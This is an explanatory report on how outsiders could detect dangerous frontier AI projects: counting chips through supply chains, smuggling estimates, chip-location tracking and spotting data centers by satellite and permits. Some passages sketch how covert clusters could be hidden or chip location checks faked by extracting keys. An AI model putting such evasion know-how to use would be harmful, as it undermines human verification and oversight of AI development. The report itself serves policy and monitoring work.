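# How Much Warning Outsiders Could Get of Dangerous AI Projects

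## What counts as warning, and for whom

Warning means evidence that an AI project may produce a dangerous capability, available to people outside the project while there is still time to respond. The capabilities that worry governments include finding and exploiting flaws in software, helping novices make biological or chemical weapons, and acting outside anyone's control. Some of these are already close. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, notes that several developers added safeguards to their 2025 models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Much of the concern about secrecy is about a later development, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as capable as skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work.

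An outside observer is anyone who does not run the project. Members of the public and independent researchers work from open sources. Regulators can demand information where the law allows it, evaluators test models that a developer chooses to show them, and foreign intelligence agencies can spy. One of these observers may know a lot about a project that another does not know exists.

### From chips to release

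Developing a frontier AI system, one of the most capable of its time, takes very large numbers of specialized chips. Analysts count these chips in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from the research group Epoch AI, converts other chips to this unit by comparing their rated speed with the H100's 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents of computing capacity at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.2 million. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies, so a list of chip owners is a poor guide to who is developing what.

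The chips need a building with power and cooling, and the public can often see the first signs of one in permits, company announcements or satellite images. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a large AI data center typically takes about 24 months in the United States, and 22 in the United Arab Emirates, to go from project approval to running chips. These estimates leave out the early work on land and permits, which is mostly private. Individual projects vary a lot, though, and OpenAI powered up the first phase of its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months. The chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so an observer who waits for them misses most of the building period.

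Outsiders see little of the research that goes on throughout an AI project. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe the run that yields a named model as the last step of a long exploration. Before that run, companies use computing power to experiment at various scales, generate synthetic training data and train models that they never release. Outsiders can get some idea of this work from hiring and publications, and could get a much better one from a spy or a talkative employee.

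Then comes the main training run. In pre-training, its first and most compute-intensive stage, developers feed the model huge amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal connections until it predicts the data well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For example, 100,000 H100s working for 90 days at a third of their rated speed would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier runs has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and sees economic reasons to keep runs from exceeding about nine months. A regulator may learn of a run if the law requires the developer to report it, and a foreign agency may learn of it by breaking into the developer's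 network.

Pre-training gives the developer a base model. In post-training, staff refine it with further examples and with rewards for good answers, alternating between adjustments and tests. They then connect it to tools and other software, and may use it inside the company before anyone else can. Outside evaluators typically get access around this point, if the developer allows it. The public can test the system only once it is released. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the announcement of a model. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, offers a guess that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it, and predicts that companies will try to lengthen that period for AGI. This guess fits the sequence of work described above.

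### Lead time and useful warning

Lead time is the time between the first sign an observer could have seen and the arrival of the capability. The capability arrives when a model in the developer's hands first has it, which may be well before release. Part of the lead time is always lost, because somebody has to notice the sign and work out what it means, and then somebody has to do something about it:

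useful warning = lead time − (time to recognize the sign + time to act)

Suppose a sign appears 18 months before a dangerous capability does. If analysts need 6 months to interpret it, and a government then needs 9 months to obtain legal powers, negotiate access or prepare defenses, there are 3 months to spare. If the analysts take 10 months instead, the warning comes a month too late.

The same arithmetic shows how much the warning time depends on where in the sequence the first sign appears. The table keeps the 6 and 9 months and assumes, again for illustration, that a developer needs 6 months of training and testing to reach the capability once its chips are running. In the last row, the developer releases the model 3 months after reaching the capability.

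| First sign | Lead time (months) | Useful warning (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of a data center, then construction at the typical US pace | 30 | 15 |
| Approval of a data center, then construction at the pace of Abilene | 19 | 4 |
| Start of the training run | 6 | −9 |
| Public release | −3 | −18 |

The first row of the table overstates how much warning an early sign gives. A new data center shows that somebody will soon have a lot of computing power, which might be used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions. Early signs are usually vague and take longer to interpret than evidence from a finished model, so the 6 months for interpretation should probably be longer at the top of the table and shorter at the bottom. Early detection still gives more warning on these numbers, but by less than the table suggests.

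Organizations also lose time. In a paper on strategic surprise, the Hoover Institution (2026) lists reasons why governments miss attacks and disasters that were in some sense foreseeable. Leaders focus on current events and neglect what they think is improbable, as they did with repeated warnings of a pandemic before COVID-19. Evidence is also scattered across different offices. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, legal and cultural barriers kept foreign intelligence agencies and domestic law enforcement from sharing what they had in time. Nothing about AI makes these failures less likely, and its technical difficulty may well make them worse.

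Evidence that arrives after the fact is at the far end of the scale. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a possible agreement between the United States and China under which each would declare its large training runs in advance. Daley writes that a system that catches a forbidden run only once the model exists and someone has copied it "provides information, not a warning". The distinction matters more for software than for most weapons, because a trained model is easy to copy and the copies are hard to recover.

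Lead time can be measured only in hindsight, because nobody knows the arrival date beforehand. An agency that wants to know whether it has 3 months or 3 years must estimate how near the project is to completion, which is often what it knows least about.

### Existence, aim and closeness

An observer may know that a project exists, what it is trying to build, or how close it is to succeeding. They can be certain that it exists and still know almost nothing about how close it is to succeeding.

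The Chinese company DeepSeek is a good example. In early 2025 its models drew worldwide attention and caused a brief, sharp fall in American technology shares. An article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, points out that Chinese media had run admiring profiles of the company since its founding in 2023, with details of its pursuit of AGI, so its existence and aim had been public for more than a year. Yet senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations and many leading American developers said they were surprised by what it had achieved. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a government-led AGI effort, mentions a later analysis according to which simple extrapolation from known trends could have predicted the performance of DeepSeek's model. If so, observers failed to interpret the available information correctly, and collecting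 more would not have solved the problem.

Observers can also overestimate how close a project is to success. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* reports that several scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program to build the atomic bomb, later blamed their haste on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress, and that Western observers have at times overestimated Chinese AI. A warning system that always errs toward alarm is not a safe default, because an observer who thinks a rival is nearly there may race, or may use its one chance at a drastic response on a project that was years from success.

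Outsiders know that the leading AI companies exist, and several of these companies say openly that they want to build AGI. Outsiders know much less about how far along they are. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public and officials have limited knowledge of how most advanced models are developed and tested, especially systems that companies use only internally. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of monitoring methods, also rates the capability of secret internal systems as harder to monitor than that of systems in public use. The methods it gives for monitoring secret systems are human sources (spies, leaks, whistleblowers, interviews by international inspectors) and hacking.

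### Early arguments about monitoring

Most of these distinctions were in the literature before the present industry existed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed monitoring in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that greatly exceeds human ability. Carrigan reproduces the passage in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*. Bostrom asked whether governments would see an "intelligence explosion" coming, meaning a runaway process in which AI systems design better AI systems. Intelligence agencies did not seem to him to be looking very hard, presumably because hardly anyone expected an explosion soon. He thought that once prestigious scientists believed one might be near, the agencies would probably start watching the relevant groups and individuals, and a government could promptly nationalize any project that showed enough progress.

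According to Bostrom, the difficulty of surveillance depends on its purpose. If the goal is "only to keep track of the leading project", watching the several best-resourced projects may be enough. Preventing all unauthorized work is much harder, because many small groups and individuals can make at least some progress. Projects that need more physical capital are easier to watch. Emulating a human brain in software would need a great deal, but Bostrom thought AI research required only a personal computer, and that "some of the theoretical work could be done with pen and paper." Even so, he thought it would not be too difficult to identify most of the capable people with a serious, long-standing interest in AGI.

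Carrigan, a sociologist by background, finds the passage politically naive, particularly for assuming that technology firms don't already have close ties to the national security apparatus. If that objection is right, an observer in the firm's home government may start with far more access than Bostrom supposed, but an observer abroad would gain nothing from those ties.

The remark about personal computers no longer describes the frontier, because developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This makes Bostrom's easier task even easier. For example, Epoch AI can publish estimates of computing capacity for five named leading developers. However, none of the five is Chinese, and a secret state program would not appear on such a list. The harder task also remains. The same safety report describes distillation,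 in which developers train a cheap model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation cannot by itself push the frontier forward, but it lets small groups approach capabilities that only the leaders had a short time before. An observer who cares about a fixed level of danger, rather than who is ahead, therefore has to worry about the followers as well.

Carl Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) examines the differences between software of human-level intelligence and nuclear weapons. It starts from a dispute between writers who wanted regulation to slow the field and others who replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat it, some of them citing the failures of nuclear non-proliferation. In a later abstract, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) described the difference most relevant to warning. Nuclear weapons need rare radioactive materials and large specialized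 equipment, which inspectors can identify, while "AI research can proceed with only skilled researchers and computing hardware." Verifying an agreement would therefore take extremely intrusive monitoring of scientists and computers across a country's whole territory.

Their second point is that outsiders would have to act earlier than they do with nuclear weapons. A state that breaks a nuclear agreement can expect punishment afterwards, but one that secretly achieved an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to withstand any later sanctions, because rivals only a few months behind could be many generations of technology behind. On that view, a response has to take effect before the capability arrives, and a warning that allows only retaliation is of little use. The argument depends on progress speeding up very sharply. If it does not, late discovery does serious harm, but a rival can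 still recover. Shulman and Armstrong also thought that states would have more to gain from controlling AI than they had from controlling nuclear arms, and that early AI systems might eventually help with enforcement.

### Can a decisive project stay hidden?

One of two expectations in this literature is that nobody can hide a large project. Daley calls a big training run "a reasonably visible industrial event" because it needs chips, power and coordination, and can leave evidence before the model is complete. A project is also easier to keep secret from its own country's public than from a determined rival. The AI Futures Project thinks a company could keep AGI secret from the public for months, but expects the Chinese government to find out anyway. It points out that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

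On the second expectation, the decisive advance may be an idea, which leaves no outward trace. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute, weakens the link between a project's size and its capabilities. Daley, who defends monitoring compute for the near term, concedes this and adds that models which reason at length before answering can gain new abilities from extra compute at the time of use, with no new training run to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how enforcement changes as the compute required for a dangerous capability falls. Of the tasks it considers, finding hidden facilities is the first to become intractable. Satellite detection may start to fail below the size of a cluster of roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts.

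Defenders of the first view can answer that an idea has to be tested before it becomes a capability, usually many times and at growing scale, and that this takes hardware and people. But the hardware may already be in place. Epoch AI calculates that a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs at the same time, each on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A company with that much capacity could try out a radically better method without buying chips or building anything, and the site would look much the same from outside.

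The two expectations therefore conflict less than they first appear to. The first is mainly about whether outsiders would know that a project exists, and it is strong as long as dangerous capabilities need very large amounts of compute. The second is strongest when applied to how close a publicly known project is to a dangerous capability. They still conflict over a small, unknown group that needs little hardware. Whether such a group could reach a dangerous capability first depends on how much compute the decisive step requires.

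## Counting AI chips through the supply chain

Every frontier AI project needs chips that only a few companies can make. Outsiders can therefore estimate how many of these chips exist and then try to work out who has them.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a supply chain that depends on a few companies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced processors and also dominates the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory. That memory, called high-bandwidth memory because it moves data fast enough to keep the processor busy, comes from three firms: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Nvidia and other designers sell the finished chips, often to firms that assemble them into servers for someone else. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could build a covert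 factory for frontier AI chips today, and that this will probably hold for some years, so a secret project has to get its chips from the same few sources as everyone else.

### From company accounts to owners

Epoch AI's public count of AI chips starts with revenue. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia earned $102.3 billion from data center computing hardware in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Nvidia's comments to investors give clues about which models it sold, and press and analyst reports give prices. Dividing revenue by price gives a number of chips, so $30 billion of sales at $30,000 each would be a million chips.

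Dividing the chips among owners is harder. Nvidia has told investors several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Analysts estimate each customer's share, and Epoch AI checks their figures against what the customers spend on equipment and buildings. The analysts' estimates put Meta's share at about 11% in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia hardware would have become a smaller part of Meta's investment just as Meta was spending heavily on AI. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised its estimate of Meta's 2025 share to about 13%.

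The estimate for CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, can be checked against its revenue. CoreWeave publishes the power capacity of its data centers and has sometimes published its number of chips. Epoch AI calculated from these figures that CoreWeave's chips should have earned about $4.93 billion in 2025, and the company's actual revenue was $5.1 billion. Chips that a company designs for its own use are harder to count. In early 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million to account for volumes Amazon had disclosed, and raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's chips by 36%.

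These methods work best on companies that want investors to know how much they are buying. Import records can help with intermediaries and private buyers, because they show what entered a country under a buyer's name.

Developers need their chips before they can start a training run, so chip purchases can give advance warning. Some observers can see them earlier than others. Meta announced in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) that year. When a buyer makes no announcement, Nvidia, its suppliers and any government that licenses the export may still know about the order. Company accounts come much later. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, and it can then take weeks or months before the chips are running. Epoch AI estimates this delay at about three months for CoreWeave in early 2025 and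 about five weeks by the end of that year. An analyst who waits for quarterly accounts may therefore learn about the chips only when they are already in use. That is too late given the response times assumed earlier, 6 months to interpret a sign and 9 months to act on it.

### How large a hidden cluster could be

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures to put a rough limit on covert compute, meaning AI chips in use whose location or owner the observer does not know. Their reasoning is a subtraction:

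largest hidden cluster ≤ chips produced − chips with a known owner

According to the paper, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to their owners. The total matches Epoch AI's count in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is different. Seven companies account for nearly all of the traced chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which would be about 14.3 million H100-equivalents. CoreWeave had about 850,000 and xAI, which has since merged with SpaceX, had about 550,000.

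That leaves about 4.5 million. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of these to China as a whole. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller cloud companies, state-backed projects, businesses and research laboratories, but Epoch AI has no full breakdown of them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". They use this as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

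A bound of a million H100-equivalents does not exclude a hidden project with as much hardware as one of the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's frontier AI laboratory used about 996,000 at the end of 2025 for all its research, training and services. The largest hidden cluster is probably much smaller, though, because the untraced chips have many owners, most of whom presumably have nothing to hide.

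The bound could also easily be wrong. The step from 4.5 million to one million is a judgment, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not do the tracing that would confirm it. Subtracting one large estimate from another also magnifies errors, so a 5% error in the total makes the remainder wrong by a million. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had overstated the "Other" category by around a million H100-equivalents because it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips.

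The bound will also grow with the industry. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the world total grew at the same rate, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. If 5% of that were still unaccounted for, the bound would be 2.5 million.

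A more basic problem is that a chip with a known owner can still be used for a secret project. Epoch AI counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, whoever uses them, and does not try to establish which country they are in. If a government quietly took over part of a domestic cloud company's hardware, the count of untraced chips would not change. The bound therefore applies only to secret projects that run on untraced chips.

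### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Once chips are smuggled, observers can no longer trace them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up the publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025 and finds almost 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted or missing. To estimate the true total, Epoch AI guessed what share of smuggling comes to light. Its central guess is 25%, with a range of 10 to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. With 300,000 known chips, a detection rate of 80% would imply 375,000 in total and a rate of 10% would imply 3 million, before any discount for false allegations.

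Epoch AI made a second estimate from the number of dealers in China and how much they sell, which overlapped substantially with the first. Combining them gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, about a third of China's computing power, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The top of that range is well above the million that Koopmanschap and Barten leave unaccounted for. But these chips went to many buyers. One dealer told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time.

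Outsiders learned about the smuggling gradually. In late 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged that smuggling was still fairly small but expected it to grow. Gregory Allen said in written testimony to a US House committee that industry sources had told him large-scale operations were under way by early 2024. In mid-2024, journalists at The Information documented eight smuggling networks. CNAS (2025) later gave a central estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024.

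In one of the largest cases, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting up to $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, and allege that $510 million of it reached China in April and May 2025. In another, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000. Nobody has shown publicly that the other roughly 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did.

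| Event | First public account | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Large smuggling networks, active by early 2024 | The Information, mid-2024 | About half a year |
| Total smuggling in 2024 | CNAS, June 2025 | 6 to 17 months |
| Over $1 billion of chips, April to July 2025 | Financial Times, July 2025 | Up to 3 months |
| Supermicro servers, April and May 2025 | Indictment, early 2026 | 8 to 12 months |
| Missing Megaspeed chips, 2023 to 2025 | Bloomberg, late 2025 | Unknown, under 3 years |

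In most of these cases the public learned about the chips after a buyer would have had time to install them and finish a training run. Governments can find out sooner. The US Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the company at the center of the Supermicro case long before the indictment made the allegations public.

Nvidia was slower to confirm the smuggling in public. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time Huang had acknowledged smuggling to China. His testimony came nearly three years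 after the large smuggling networks began. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain. The testimony confirms that smuggling happens but does little to narrow estimates of its scale.

Chinese developers can also use American chips without importing them, by renting remote access to chips in other countries. At the same hearing, the committee's chairman cited reports that they were doing so in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Such rentals were generally legal as of early 2026, and Epoch AI's figures for China leave them out. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power unless it makes suppliers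 identify their customers.

### Chinese chips and DeepSeek

China also makes its own AI chips, mainly designed by Huawei. Epoch AI cites a report that Huawei made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, when Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei announces its designs well in advance. It published a roadmap in 2025 and a faster version in September 2026. Outsiders learn much later, and less exactly, how many chips it has made and where they went. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists two revisions on consecutive days in December 2026 that together cut the estimated number of Huawei chips at one Chinese site from 161,300 to 141,500. Such errors have little effect on the world total for now, but they would matter more if Chinese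 factories supplied a large share of the chips, because foreign observers would have fewer company accounts and suppliers to check.

An important project can also be too small to show up in these counts. DeepSeek, whose models surprised American officials in early 2025, said in its December 2024 technical report that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. That is about 0.01% of 20.2 million, far less than the error in any estimate of ownership.

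American officials have disputed how complete that picture is. In June 2025, six months after the V3 report, a senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to large volumes of H100s, which it could not legally buy. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In February 2026, before DeepSeek released its next model, another senior official told Reuters that the company had already trained it on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, despite the export ban. Both officials spoke anonymously, and neither published evidence, so outsiders cannot check their claims. But the second claim suggests that a government can sometimes learn which chips a foreign developer used before the model is released.

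### Tracking chips from the factory

If governments agreed to limit AI development, they could track each chip from the factory instead of estimating later where it went. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue that this would be more reliable than searching for secret data centers. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000, and might be able to combine those clusters through distributed training (training one model across many sites). Chips are also closer to what an agreement would regulate. Most of the world's data center power is used for things other than AI, so inspectors who started from buildings would visit many irrelevant sites, including some that run classified government networks. Monitors who tracked chips would have fewer than 20 fabrication plants to watch.

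Monitors would first record where each chip is, at the factory or through declarations and inspections, and then make sure it stays there. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras. Alternatively, a chip could prove its location by exchanging signals with servers in known places, since the time a reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. This method depends on a secret cryptographic key stored in the chip. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, and Scher and Thiergart think that existing hardware probably needs better protection against tampering.

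Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly optimistic about tracking chips because a register of individual chips, unlike a search for hidden facilities, can work at any scale, and because governments could, in the worst case, halt production at the few essential plants. They assess only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and political obstacles.

Those obstacles are large, because tracking needs the cooperation of the countries that make and hold the chips. An intelligence agency cannot install cameras in an unwilling rival's data centers. Scher and Thiergart also point out that the definition of an AI chip may not last. If developers learned to pool ordinary gaming processors for large training runs, monitors would have to track consumer hardware too, which would greatly intrude on privacy. Tracking new chips also does not locate the millions already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten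 expect most of these to be declared when an agreement begins, but inspectors would still have to search for the rest.

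## Finding data centers from satellites, permits and power use

A chip that nobody has tracked still needs a building, electricity and cooling. Large AI data centers need so much of each that outsiders can find many of them and estimate how much computing power is inside. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) launched a public database with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing power at the time. The database now has estimates for 96 sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts their share of the world's AI computing power at 46% on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval from 30 to 79%. The database concentrates on large sites and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024, so the remaining computing power is not necessarily hidden.

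### From a news story to an estimate of computing power

Epoch AI's staff usually start by reading company announcements, news, commercial databases and social media, then look for the site in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, for example, they searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They find some data centers by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for one of Meta's in Ohio.

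Finding a site without any such lead is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst who also worked on Epoch AI's database, concludes that satellite images are good for following construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, partly because the buildings can look too generic.

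Three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs, but counting fans requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centers normally need an air quality permit, and the application may list the generators, the planned buildings and the owner. Operators often install enough generators to power the whole site, so the generators' total capacity can help outsiders estimate its power use, though this method is becoming less reliable for the largest data centers.

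Cooling is the main clue to power, because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, so that the type and size of a unit and its fans give an estimate of how much heat it can remove. The rest is arithmetic:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, and the overhead covers heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. At one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts of cooling.

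To estimate the number of chips from the IT power, Epoch AI divides it by the power needed per chip, including the chip's share of the servers and network. It rarely knows which chips a building contains, so it infers the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. The first building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene has 103 megawatts of IT power. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, that is enough for 50,000 chips of Nvidia's GB200 generation, equivalent to about 127,000 H100s. Cost can also be estimated from power. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the building and its contents come to about $3.9 billion.

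Judging by manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. The errors seen in practice are smaller. Where the analysts had another figure to compare with, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of it. They think 80% of their IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so if they estimated 100 megawatts, the true figure would usually be between 71 and 140. That range may be slightly too narrow, because they had tuned the model on the same reference data.

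The margin also holds only if the analysts have identified the equipment correctly. They first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of chips. Satellite images are also unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, so analysts need to know something about the owner to estimate the number of AI chips from megawatts.

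### Sixteen months at Abilene

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the first land clearing to May 31, 2024, and full operation of the first building to about September 26, 2025, almost 16 months later. Oracle, which owns the chips, began delivering them in June 2025, about 13 months after the clearing. This may be why Phillips-Robins and colleagues gave a construction time of 13 months.

Sixteen months of construction and 6 months of training and testing add up to 22 months. Subtracting the 15 months assumed earlier for interpreting a sign and acting on it would leave 7 months of useful warning. An observer who noticed the site only when the cooling units were in place, in late June 2025, would have been 6 months too late.

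The 7 months also depend on somebody seeing bare earth and knowing what it is for. In May 2024 the future site of a large data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, had two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units. Until Khazna, the developer, announced the project five months later, an outsider looking at satellite images would have had little reason to pick out that site.

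Once a site is known, satellite images are very useful for checking its owner's claims. The Federation of American Scientists compared Khazna's announcements with images of its Ajman site. In April 2025 the company said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the frame was only nearing completion around August. Khazna had also promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but it later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase. Anyone who relied on the original date would have expected the computing power more than a year too early.

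It is harder to tell from above when a finished building starts operating. At Abilene, the third and fourth buildings looked complete on March 24, 2026, but had fewer cars parked outside than the two already in use. A month later, a post by Oracle implied that only the first two were running. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that its analysts then moved their opening date for the next two buildings from April 1 to late May, and for the last two from July to November. When they have no better evidence, they assume that a building opens 150 days after its roof is finished, to allow time for fitting out the interior and installing the chips.

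Forecasts from a year ago give some idea of how far ahead the method works. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected total power at Abilene to pass 1 gigawatt in July 2026, and its later estimates imply that this happened around November, about four months later than forecast. It also expected xAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Its current estimate is 1.1 million, about a fifth lower. Both errors are small given that construction takes one to three years.

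Plans for later years are less dependable. Another Stargate campus, in Shackelford County, across the county line from Abilene, had no working capacity in spring 2026. Epoch AI projected that it would reach 2 gigawatts and 4.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. That is more than two years' notice of a campus with four times Abilene's computing power. But OpenAI had also planned to expand Abilene itself to 2.1 gigawatts, and then decided to put the capacity elsewhere.

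### How small a data center can be and still stand out

The sites described so far need 100 megawatts or more. Koopmanschap and Barten examine what happens to the visible signs as a facility shrinks.

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Visible cooling | Where else that equipment is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly very large buildings |
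| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a building that small is suspicious. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities with 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable. Facilities with 1,000 look like ordinary commercial buildings, and a facility with 100 fits into a 12-meter container with nothing distinctive on the outside. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder at every size, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

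Data centers are visible by their heat, so the detection limit is a level of power use, and more computing fits under it as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of IT power, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028. Power per H100-equivalent would fall from about 1.2 kilowatts to 0.44. At the later figure, 10 megawatts of IT power would run about 23,000 H100-equivalents.

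The best direct test of the 10-megawatt limit is a program Joshua Clymer published in 2025 that picks out data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four sites below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample was small, so the perfect score above 10 megawatts doesn't rule out a substantial miss rate. A program that finds 20 sites out of 20, for example, could still have a true miss rate as high as 14%. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on this single analysis. The analysis shows that detection is possible at that size, but an intelligence agency with better images might detect smaller sites.

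A high detection rate is also not enough to make a search practical, because hidden sites are rare. Suppose that 2 sites among 1,000 candidates are hidden AI data centers, and that a classifier detects 95% of hidden sites and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

true hits = 2 × 0.95 = 1.9

false alarms = 998 × 0.05 ≈ 50

About 2 of the 52 flagged sites are real, so about 96% of the flags are false alarms. The flags are still useful because they cut the list from 1,000 sites to 52, few enough for inspectors to visit. A second test that was equally accurate and whose errors were independent of the first test's would leave about 2 real sites and 2 or 3 false alarms.

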